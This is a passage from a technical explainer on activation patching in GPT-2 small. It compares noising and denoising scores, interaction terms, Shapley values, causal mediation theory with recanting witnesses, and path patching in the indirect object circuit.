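The disagreement is clearest in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for every head over 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the corrupted sentence in each pair had three unrelated names. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, with heads and layers numbered from zero, and the ranks are out of 144. Induction heads and duplicate token heads both help the model detect the repeated name.

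| Head | Role | Pure indirect (denoising) | Rank | Total indirect (noising) | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | 1 | +0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | 4 | +0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | +1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | 19 | +1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
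| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | +0.544 | 5 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

Head L9H9 accounts for 70% of the total effect of 3.68 when measured by denoising, but 8% when measured by noising. For this head, the total effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect of 2.575, a pure direct effect of 3.386 and an interaction of −2.281. Head L8H6 has the highest score by noising but appears slightly harmful by denoising.

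Much of this follows from the choice of corrupted sentence, which is about Anna, Peter and Susan and doesn't contain "Mary" or "John", the names whose logits define the outcome. If we patch the clean output of a duplicate token head into the corrupted run, the later heads may receive the signal that a name has been repeated, but the name movers can only copy Anna, Peter or Susan, so the logit difference between Mary and John hardly changes. L9H9 is different because its clean output already contains "Mary".

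Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this advantage of late components. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Patching the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer, but patching the head's does not. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the results of everything upstream, including the head's copying.

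Noising measures how much the clean run depends on the head. The clean run depends heavily on detecting the repeated name, so L5H5 and L3H0 score high. Noising L9H9 reduces performance by only 0.294, since something else makes up for most of the loss. Noising places all nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, the size of the circuit, whereas denoising places only L5H5 there. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

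*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports that heads L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 show almost no effect when patched alone but contribute in pairs. The first two are name movers, which also have modest noising scores in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results. L4H11 matches less well because it ranks seventh in those results.

The sign of an interaction is not enough to tell whether a component acts like an input to an AND gate or an OR gate. The induction heads have a positive interaction and fit the AND gate description, because they need the later heads to act on their signal. L10H7 also has a positive interaction, yet it pushes the model towards the wrong name in both runs. L9H6 has a negative interaction, but it helps in the corrupted run and does harm in the clean run, whereas an input to an ideal OR gate would at worst become useless.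 A negative interaction also does not show which components make up for a loss. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the experimenter also patches the name movers.

The curvature formula better explains another pattern. The circuit's three heads in the last layer have the smallest interactions of the 26, at 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021. After these heads, only one MLP and the final rescaling can introduce curvature.

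All these scores are averages over 1,000 sentence pairs, which is enough to make them precise. But for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs is larger than the average, so the average is a poor guide to an individual sentence.

Researchers could reduce the interaction by using more similar inputs, but they might then miss part of the mechanism. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly match. But the swapped sentence still repeats a name, so none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the names are unrelated.

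### Does the pure effect isolate the component?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the effect that flows only through the component. On this reading, the noising score is this effect plus a contribution from the interaction with the bypass, so denoising would be the cleaner measurement.

Their proof shows that the pure indirect effect is a path-specific effect, one that travels along a chosen set of paths while the others are blocked. A blocked bypass keeps its corrupted value, so it still enters the stream, and later layers still combine it with the component's output. The pure indirect effect of L9H9 is therefore the effect of inserting its output into a model that is otherwise running on the corrupted prompt about Anna, Peter and Susan.

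We can test whether the pure effect is special by swapping the roles of the two inputs, so that the clean input becomes the baseline, as it was for Anderson and colleagues. With the invented numbers:

new pure indirect effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a) = 4 − 5 = −1

new total indirect effect = Y(a′) − Y(a′, M(a)) = 1 − 3 = −2

new interaction = −2 − (−1) = −1

Before the swap, the pure effect was 2, the total effect 1 and the interaction −1. The swap exchanges the two indirect effects and reverses their signs, but leaves the interaction unchanged. This happens with any numbers, because exchanging a and a′ does not change the formula for the interaction. So the noising score, which supposedly contained an impurity, is minus the pure indirect effect of the reverse change. The two effects run along opposite edges of the parallelogram, which gives no reason to treat either one as purer.

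In medicine there is often a natural baseline, such as the absence of a drug or of acid reflux, and it makes sense to ask what the mediator would do without the exposure. For a sentence about Mary and John, the baseline is another sentence that the experimenter chose, "When Anna and Peter went to the store", rather than the absence of a sentence. If anything, the clean run is the better baseline for explaining how the model names Mary, because that is the run in which it does so.

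Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, recommend choosing between the two decompositions according to the question. Researchers who take a direct effect for granted and ask whether there is also a mediated effect should use the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, which in patching means noising. Those who take the mediated effect for granted and ask whether anything bypasses the mediator should use the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect. For researchers who only want to describe what happens, Nguyen and colleagues see no reason to prefer either decomposition and recommend reporting both. They don't regard having two answers as a weakness of the method. The original question arbitrarily assumed that the total effect consists of two parts that do not interact.

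Averaging the two indirect effects would treat the inputs equally but discard the difference between the effects. In the table of gates, the averaged effect is 0.5 for AND, OR and the simple average of the two signals.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Despite their description of the pure effect, Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not recommend replacing noising with denoising. They show that ranking components by the pure indirect effect also has failures, and they argue that researchers should report the interaction as a finding instead of trying to remove it. Their argument follows Ikram and VanderWeele, who observe that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance, although it may correspond to a real biological process.

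Ikram and VanderWeele give clownfish as one example. All clownfish are born male, and one adult in each group becomes female. The female therefore comes from the males, but she also needs a male to produce offspring. Dividing the offspring between a male effect and a female effect would miss how the fish reproduce.

For a network, the interaction first of all indicates how far to trust a single score. If it is near zero, noising and denoising agree for that component and that pair of inputs. If it is large, the component's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, and a ranking by either score may leave out part of the mechanism. With exact patching, the check takes only about twice as many runs as noising alone. (Researchers often use gradient approximations in large models, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test the interaction with those.)

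The sign and size of the interaction may also suggest what a component does. Vaidvanathan and colleagues distinguish backup compensation (a negative interaction), context-specific mechanisms (a positive interaction and almost no pure effect) and harmful mechanisms (a positive interaction and a negative pure effect). These patterns match the roles of many heads in the indirect object circuit, but Wang and colleagues had already worked out those roles, partly by disabling whole groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 small divides this task among unusually distinct groups of heads. They expect the interactions to be mixtures that are hard to interpret when functions are spread across many components.

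Even in this circuit, each head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole is summarized by a single number. L8H6 has an interaction of +1.236, but this number alone is not enough to determine how much of the interaction involves the induction heads, the name movers or any other part of the network.

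## Why the scores of many components do not add up

We have to patch more than one component at a time to find out which parts of a model a component interacts with. Suppose a model has only two components, A and B, and no other route from input to output. Each carries a signal that is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The output is 1 in the clean run, and the table shows how far it falls when we patch in corrupted activations.

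| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Sum | Patch both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, patching either component takes the output to 0, and patching the other as well can't lower it further, so adding the two scores counts the same loss twice. With an OR gate, either component can keep the output at 1 by itself, so each scores 0 although the output depends entirely on the pair.

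The last column shows the cross-component interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate scores. Its sign is the opposite of the mediated interaction's, which was +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The signs differ because the mediated interaction is how much a component's effect grows when the rest of the model changes from corrupted to clean, while the cross-component interaction is how much that effect grows when another component changes from clean to corrupted.

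In medical research too, separate estimates of each mediator's share of an effect can total more than 100%. This can happen when one mediator affects another, because the path through both then counts twice. Even when no mediator affects another, the separate effects may not sum to the joint effect if the mediators interact in their effects on the outcome. *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Mediators* (2019) cites VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2014) for this observation.

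### A term for every subset

Let Y(S) be the logit difference when we run the model on the clean input and patch every component in the set S. Y(∅) is then the ordinary clean run, and the joint effect of a set C is Y(∅) − Y(C). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that this joint effect is the sum of the noising scores of the components in C, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For a pair, the term is:

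xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

= [Y(A) − Y(A, B)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)]

The second line is the effect of patching B when A is already corrupted, minus the effect of patching B alone. The term for three components is the change in a pair's interaction once we patch the third. In general, for a set T:

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

For a single component, this formula gives its noising score. The terms for all non-empty subsets T of C add up to the joint effect because every Y(R) cancels except Y(∅) and Y(C). If a non-empty R leaves out three components of C, Y(R) appears in the term for R itself, in three terms for sets with one more component, in three for sets with two more, and in one for the set with three more. The signs alternate, so the total is 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. The same cancellation happens for any non-empty R that leaves out at least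 one component. Y(∅) does not cancel because the empty set has no term of its own, and Y(C) appears only in the term for C, so the sum is Y(∅) − Y(C).

This proof uses nothing about neural networks, so the decomposition holds for any quantity that we can measure with each subset patched. However, it simplifies the analysis only if most of the terms are negligible. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 67,108,837 interaction terms, of which 325 are pairwise. All 144 heads together have about 2 × 10⁴³, of which 10,296 are pairwise.

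Measuring the pairs is not always enough. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, discuss an example in which 100 fishermen overfish a lake, although 10 would be enough to kill all the fish. Stopping 90 of the fishermen would not save any fish, because the remaining 10 could still kill them all. Every term for a set of 90 or fewer fishermen is therefore zero. The first nonzero terms are for sets of 91, and there are 1.9 trillion such sets.

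### Removing the whole circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured several joint effects on their 1,000 pairs of indirect object sentences.

| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching every head lowers the logit difference less than patching the circuit alone does. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain it. Patching the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75. If the clean run starts near 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured, this leaves the difference at about −1.2, and the model prefers "John". Patching the other 118 heads as well raises it by 1.08.

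The same 118 heads therefore add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is not. The change, −2.52, is the cross-component interaction between the two groups. The circuit also has no fixed share of the total effect. Its share is 129% if we divide 4.75 by 3.68.

The figure of 1.44 also measures how faithful the circuit is. A circuit is faithful if the model performs about as well after everything outside the circuit is ablated. This test patches many components at once, so its result includes all the interactions among them, and the scores of individual heads are not enough to predict it.

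Within the circuit, the 26 separate noising scores sum to 5.66, while the joint effect is 4.75, so the 67 million interaction terms must add up to −0.91. We can get this total from one extra run per pair of sentences, but it may be modest only because much larger terms cancel.

### What the sign of a pair's interaction means

Some individual pairs do have large interactions. The table lists two pairs of heads from the indirect object circuit and one pair of MLPs from the Greater-Than task.

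| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 (induction) and L8H6 (S-inhibition) | 1.082 | 1.214 | 1.793 | −0.503 |
| L8H6 and L10H7 (negative name mover) | 1.214 | −1.249 | 0.595 | +0.630 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 1.107 | +0.216 |

Patching L8H6 stops much of L5H5's signal from reaching the answer, so L5H5's score falls from 1.082 to 0.579. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head.

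L10H7's negative score also depends on L8H6. Patching L8H6 raises it from −1.25 to −0.62, so the interaction between the two heads is positive. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover follow this pattern.

The 36 negative interactions add up to −3.49 and the eight positive ones to +2.62, for a total of −0.87. The total for the circuit is −0.91, so the interactions in the remaining 281 pairs and all the larger sets nearly cancel, adding only about −0.04. These interactions are not all small, however, as the backup heads show.

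If a backup head takes over from the name movers, its score should rise when we patch them. When we patch all three name movers, L10H2's score rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2's rises from −0.36 (harmful) to +0.24 (helpful). Neither is among the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like name movers. Of those four, only L10H6's score rises noticeably, by 0.10. So, at least by this measure, a head's resemblance to a name mover is a poor predictor of whether it compensates for losing one.

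Earlier work by Hanna and colleagues described the early MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A chain should produce negative interactions, since patching an early MLP removes part of a later one's input. MLP0 does have negative interactions with the next three MLPs, from −0.29 to −0.39. But MLP2 has positive interactions with both MLP1 (+0.22) and MLP3 (+0.13), which suggests that its function overlaps with theirs.

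When an interaction is positive, the separate scores add up to less than the joint effect, and when it is negative, they add up to more. Either sign can have different causes. A positive interaction may arise because two components can replace each other, or because a harmful component depends on a helpful one. A negative interaction may arise because two components are steps in a chain, or because they carry parallel signals that are both necessary. Two components can also be related in several ways at once. In the chain that Hanna and colleagues described, MLP3 relies on MLP2, but their interaction is positive, presumably because their overlap outweighs the dependence.

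The sign of the interaction also depends on whether we noise or denoise. If we denoise the two-component gates, the AND gate has scores of 0 and 0 and the OR gate has scores of 1 and 1. The joint effect is still 1 for both gates, so both interactions change sign.

### Redundant causes

Philosophers have long discussed the problem that the OR gate poses. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If we removed one throw at a time, the bottle would still break each time, and we would conclude that neither throw broke it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss components for this reason. For example, if two active neurons can each push a later neuron close to its maximum activation, removing only one makes little difference.

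In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act at once. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's gets there. Backup heads are an example in neural networks. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to discover than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate a component they already know about and look for others that start to affect the output.

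That works only if they can find the original component. With a perfect backup, removing the original would not change the output either. Noising detects L9H9 only because the rest of the model does not fully make up for its loss. We also cannot tell perfect preemption from overdetermination by measuring the output alone, because in both cases the separate scores are 0 and the joint effect is 1. We would have to check whether B's own activation changes when we patch A.

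Mueller argues that missing even a few components could bias researchers' understanding of a model, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Effects in a network are a matter of degree, so a partly redundant component will still have some effect. But researchers usually keep only the components whose scores exceed a threshold, so they can still miss a component whose redundancy lowers its score.

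Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that components with the same function would more often add to one another's effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, have since found cases between overdetermination and simple addition. MLP1 and MLP2 overlap, but their separate scores capture 0.89 of their joint effect of 1.107. L10H2 is closer to being missed, because its score is about six times as large without the name movers.

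Mueller recommended using both noising and denoising, and Chen and colleagues built a search method that does this. They applied it to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and removed inputs from the gates it identified. For AND gates, removing two inputs changed the model's predictions about as much as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak evidence of redundancy because the method identifies such inputs by their small effect under noising.

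Better evidence comes from comparing the gates with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same role, as we would expect if they can replace each other, while those to an AND gate typically had different roles. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates, which fits Mueller's expectation that effects are usually additive.

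The combined method also makes circuit searches more repeatable. A search that uses only noising can discard one input to an OR gate, which makes the other input essential, so the search keeps it. Which input it keeps depends on the order of testing or on the random starting values. Chen and colleagues repeated each search 30 times and found that the circuits varied less with the combined method. But the fuller circuits it produced were not significantly more faithful, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

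Their proof assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. If gates are nested, noising and denoising can both miss a component. Suppose the output requires A together with either B or C. Noising B has no effect because C is still clean, and denoising B has no effect because A is still corrupted. The same is true of C, so both score zero in either direction, although noising both in a clean run changes the output from 1 to 0. To find them, we have to test the pair, and a redundant group of three would require testing triples. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only methods that search over combinations are guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such methods are impractical for current models.

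### Dividing a joint effect

Statisticians have treated interacting mediators as a block, switched them one at a time, or averaged over the possible orders of switching. The table shows the results of each method for the gates, starting from the clean run. Paired numbers are the effects assigned to A and B.

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| One block | 1 | 1 |
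| A first, then B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B first, then A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average over orders | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines the block version, the multivariate natural indirect effect, as the effect of changing all the mediators together while the treatment stays on. In a network, this means noising the whole set at once. It gives the correct joint effect for both gates, but, as *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk* (2026) acknowledges, it does not attribute that effect to individual mediators.

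The block is more useful in medicine than in a network. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) considers a mediator M₁ that depends on another mediator, M₂. Isolating the effect through M₁ requires knowing the outcome when M₂ has one value for its influence on M₁ and a different value for its direct influence on the outcome. No patient can have both values at once, so researchers can estimate the block's effect but not M₁'s. In a network, researchers can create this combination by patching, and the block of all 144 heads gives only the total effect.

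Smaller blocks are more informative, but adding mediators to a block may reduce its effect. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* analyses a trial of a drug that lowers weight and the risk of heart disease. Body weight and waist circumference together accounted for 12.3% of the drug's benefit, less than either did alone. Adding them to a block of other risk factors, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, lowered that block's share from 46.0% to 31.4%. The confidence intervals for all three percentages run from below zero to above 90%, so these falls may be noise. The fall from 4.75 to 3.68 for the heads of GPT-2 small is much larger than the margins of error of about 0.15.

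Switching mediators one at a time does divide the effect. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) gives a general formula, which for three patched components becomes:

Y(∅) − Y(A, B, C) = [Y(∅) − Y(A)] + [Y(A) − Y(A, B)] + [Y(A, B) − Y(A, B, C)]

The intermediate outcomes cancel, so the parts always add up to the joint effect, but each component's part depends on the order in which we patch the components. In the OR gate, whichever of A and B we patch second is assigned the whole effect. The circuit of 26 heads accounts for 4.75 of the total effect if we patch it before the other heads and 2.24 if we patch it after them.

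For the same reason, subtraction is an unreliable way to find a mediator's effect. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) shows that one mediator's effect need not equal the joint effect minus the effect of all the others. In the OR gate, the joint effect is 1, and the effects of A and B are both 0. Subtracting B's effect from the joint effect gives 1, which is A's effect after we have already patched B.

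We can avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them, which gives the Shapley value, developed by economists to divide the proceeds of cooperation. It equals a component's own score plus an equal share of every interaction term that includes it. Each component gets 0 + 1/2 for the OR gate and 1 − 1/2 for the AND gate. The values add up to the joint effect, and two components that have the same role get the same value. If patching all the components is equivalent to changing the input, noising and denoising also give the same values, because each order of patching in one direction is the reverse of an order in the other.

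Singal and Michailidis apply the Shapley value to the broken bottle and give Suzy and Billy half the responsibility each. Natural effects measured from a baseline where nobody throws would give each of them full responsibility. The Shapley value also gives each of the 100 fishermen a hundredth of the blame for the dead fish.

These are reasonable ways to divide responsibility for an output after the fact, but they are less useful for predicting what an intervention will do. Removing a component with a Shapley value of 0.5 may eliminate the whole effect or change nothing, depending on whether the component belongs to an AND gate or an OR gate. Singal and Michailidis acknowledge that interactions matter to anyone who wants to know the effects of interventions, but say that this is not their objective. It is often the objective of interpretability researchers, who may want to edit or disable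 part of a model. For the 118 heads outside the circuit, the Shapley value of about 0.2 is the average of a benefit of 1.44 and a harm of 1.08, so it does not show how large either effect is.

We can also leave the interaction undivided. *Decomposition, identification and multiply robust estimation of natural mediation effects* (Xia and Chan, 2022) splits a joint indirect effect into one part for each mediator and a remainder for interaction. For the gates, we could report the separate scores and an interaction of +1 or −1, which preserves the difference between OR and AND. This is easy to read with two mediators, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* goes further by separating interactions that involve mediation from those that do not. But with 26 heads, a single remainder would combine 67 million terms, and a full list would be too long to read.

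Computing exact Shapley values generally requires all the subsets too, but we can estimate them from a random sample of orders. Singal and Michailidis also extend the method to divide an effect among the connections of a causal graph, and prove that the variance of their estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. With 900 samples, the calculation for one connection took about 90 seconds on a graph with three layers of seven variables and around seven hours on one with five layers.

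An ordinary Shapley value for heads gives equal weight to every order of patching. It therefore splits the −0.503 interaction of L5H5 and L8H6 equally between them, even though the signal passes only from L5H5 to L8H6.

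## Components that feed other components

The induction head L5H5 works partly through a later head, L8H6, so its noising score drops by nearly half once we corrupt L8H6. A transformer is compositional in this third sense because its layers are functions applied in sequence. L5H5's score combines its effects along every path to the output. To separate them, we have to measure the effects of paths instead of components.

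### Four paths through two mediators

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* takes heavy drinking as the treatment and blood pressure as the outcome. One mediator, M₁, is body mass index. The other, M₂, is the level of GGT, a liver enzyme. Body mass index affects GGT but not the reverse, so drinking can affect blood pressure along four paths: through neither mediator, through M₁ alone, through M₂ alone, and through M₁ and then M₂. The outcome under treatment a is:

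Y(a, M₁(a), M₂(a, M₁(a)))

The letter a appears four times, once for each path in the order just given. To measure the effect of one path, we change its a to a′ and hold the other three fixed. Each of those three can be fixed at either a or a′, so every path has 2³ = 8 versions of its effect. Picking one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect. These correspond to the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which we can switch the paths one at a time. With n mediators, each able to affect all later ones, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! orders, so three mediators give 8! = 40,320 orders.

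In data on 1,275 men from the Russian city of Izhevsk, the choice of version hardly mattered. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.6 millimetres of mercury, and the part of that increase that went through GGT alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 in every version. The evidence for interactions was weak.

Inside a transformer we should expect more interaction, because an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and the two can come from different places. Here is an invented example with an early head E and a later head L. Let x be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and let:

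E = x

L = x × E

logit difference = x + E + 2L

The logit difference is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If we start from the clean run and corrupt what L reads directly from the input, the logit difference falls by 2, and then corrupting what L reads from E changes nothing. If we corrupt them in the opposite order, we attribute the drop of 2 to the path through E and L, and nothing to the path through L alone. Each result occurs in half of the 24 orders.

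*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* also defines a summary effect for each path by averaging over the 24 orders. This summary effect is the Shapley value with paths in place of components, and it equals 1 for each of L's two paths. The paper gives no intuitive interpretation of the summary effect when there are two or more mediators.

### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines the effect along any chosen set of paths. We choose which edges of the causal graph to keep open and block the rest. A variable receives the current value of its cause along an open edge, and the value that cause would have had under the baseline treatment along a blocked edge. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing the treatment in this modified model.

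In their example, AIDS patients take AZT, a harsh drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. For this we need two values of pneumonia for the same patient. We use the value with AZT to calculate pneumonia's direct effect on survival, and the value without AZT to determine which antibiotics the patient takes.

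Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, named after a witness who changes his story. A recanting witness is any variable that has an open path from the treatment and both an open path and a blocked path to the outcome. The same question about painkillers involves no recanting witness. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we need only the value headaches would take without AZT.

Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes. They prove the negative result by constructing two models that no experiment can distinguish. In these models, there are three equally common kinds of patient, and R is a symptom that the treatment affects.

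| Kind of patient | Model 1: R untreated | Model 1: R treated | Model 2: R untreated | Model 2: R treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third | yes | no | no | no |

In both models, two-thirds of untreated patients have the symptom, compared with one-third of treated patients. A second variable, V, always equals R. The outcome occurs if R or V is present, and half the time otherwise. The models therefore agree on the result of every experiment, including those that set R or V directly.

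The path-specific effect of the treatment through V only is 1/6 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2. In this calculation, V depends on whether the patient would have the symptom with treatment, while the direct effect of R on the outcome depends on whether the patient would have it without treatment. In Model 1, every patient has the symptom in one of the two conditions, so the outcome is certain. In Model 2, the third kind of patient has it in neither, so the probability of the outcome is 5/6. The effect is the difference between this probability and the probability without treatment, which is 5/6 in both models.

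An experiment shows how common R is with and without treatment, but not how often the same patient would have R in both cases. Linear models avoid this problem, as Avin and colleagues note, because the effect of a path in a linear model depends only on average changes.

In the drinking example, 24 of the 32 effects depend on the correlation between a man's body mass index as a heavy drinker and the index he would have had otherwise. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* varies this correlation from 0 to 1 because the data contain no information about it. The other eight effects are versions of the direct effect and of the effect through GGT alone. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies an effect of the latter kind, in which the first mediator stays at its baseline value throughout.

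We can't identify any effect through body mass index without assuming something about the correlation. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that if we switch the four paths in one particular order, we pass through five outcomes and can identify all but the middle one from data. The two effects through the first mediator are the differences between that middle outcome and the outcomes just before and after it, so we can estimate their sum but not either effect separately.

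### Interventions on nodes, edges and paths

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, arrange interventions by how finely they can distinguish between causal routes. A node intervention gives a variable one value for everything it affects. An edge intervention can give it different values for the different variables it directly affects. A path intervention can also give it different values along routes that start with the same edge. Each type includes the one before it as a special case.

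The natural effects are edge interventions on the treatment. For example, Y(a′, M(a)) sends a along the edge to the mediator and a′ along the edge to the outcome. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses edge interventions to restate the recanting witness criterion, which says that we can identify a path-specific effect only if we can give each edge leaving the treatment a single treatment value. An effect that needs two values on the same edge is a path intervention with no equivalent edge intervention.

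Some edge interventions could be carried out as real experiments. The interventionist account of Robins, Richardson and Shpitser splits the treatment into parts that act on different edges. Suppose the nicotine in cigarettes affects heart disease only by raising blood pressure, and everything else in the smoke affects it only by other routes. A person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the other exposures of a smoker, which is the combination in Y(a, M(a′)). Researchers could measure this outcome in a trial without having to combine two incompatible treatments in one person. Effects defined this way are called separable effects.

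Dividing the alcohol doesn't help with a recanting witness. In the drinking example, the path through body mass index alone and the path through body mass index and GGT both begin with the effect of alcohol on weight. Each man has only one body mass index, however we divide the alcohol. To separate the two paths, we would have to split the index itself into a part that acts on the liver and a part that acts on blood pressure.

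In a network, we can run the model on both inputs and record E(a) and E(a′), which gives us both values of the witness for every pair of inputs. We can then send one value to L and the other to the rest of the model. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated something like this when they remarked that it might be possible to construct joint responses to conflicting treatments for the logic gates of a digital circuit, though not in general.

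Even patching a single head relies on this ability, because the stream that feeds both the head and its bypass is a recanting witness. Patching still computes the path-specific outcome exactly, because the theorem of Avin and colleagues is about experiments in which each variable has one value at a time, and patching isn't limited in this way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that noising scores do not isolate a component's effect. The reason to doubt the scores is instead the interaction, which would remain even if we could identify every effect from data.

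### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their work on indirect objects, to measure how one head influences the queries, keys or values of another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. To noise only the edge from E to L:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the output of every component.
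2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output of E.
3. Take the clean stream that enters L, subtract E's clean output and add E's corrupted output. Recompute L from the result. Everything between E and L keeps its clean output.
4. Run the model on the clean input again with L's new output in place, and measure the logit difference.

Step 3 works because the stream is a sum, so we can replace one term in one component's input without changing any other component's input. In step 4, the components after L respond to its new output. To isolate the direct path from L to the final output, we keep those later components at their clean values too.

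Ordinary activation patching is a node intervention on E, since every later component receives the same corrupted output. Path patching is an edge intervention on E. From the point of view of the input it is a path intervention, because the corrupted input affects the answer only along routes that pass from E directly to L. The invented example shows the difference:

| What we corrupt | Logit difference | Fall |
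|---|---|---|
| E's output, for everything after it | 1 | 3 |
| E's output, for the final sum only | 3 | 1 |
| E's output, for L only | 2 | 2 |
| L's output | 2 | 2 |

E's score of 3 consists of 1 that it contributes directly and 2 that goes through L. L's score is the same 2, counted again. Two unconnected heads could also have scores of 3 and 2, and only the third row shows that L depends on E.

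For larger sets of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections. With a separate copy of x for each path, its output is:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

These are the four paths of the drinking example, with f₀ as the first mediator and f₁ as the second. If all four copies of the input are the same, the formula gives the output of the original network. We can corrupt only the path through both layers by setting x₃ to the corrupted input and leaving the other copies clean. The first layer appears twice, so the rewriting duplicates the witness as well as the treatment.

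They use this to test hypotheses about which paths matter. They corrupt every path that a hypothesis leaves out and measure how much the output changes on each example. The hypothesis scores 100% if the output never changes, 0% if it does only as well as a chosen baseline, and below zero if it does worse.

One test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the standard explanation, a previous token head in an early layer marks "athan" as coming after "N". An induction head at the second "N" uses this mark to find "athan" and copies it. So the induction head's key should depend on the previous token head, while its query and value should depend directly on the tokens.

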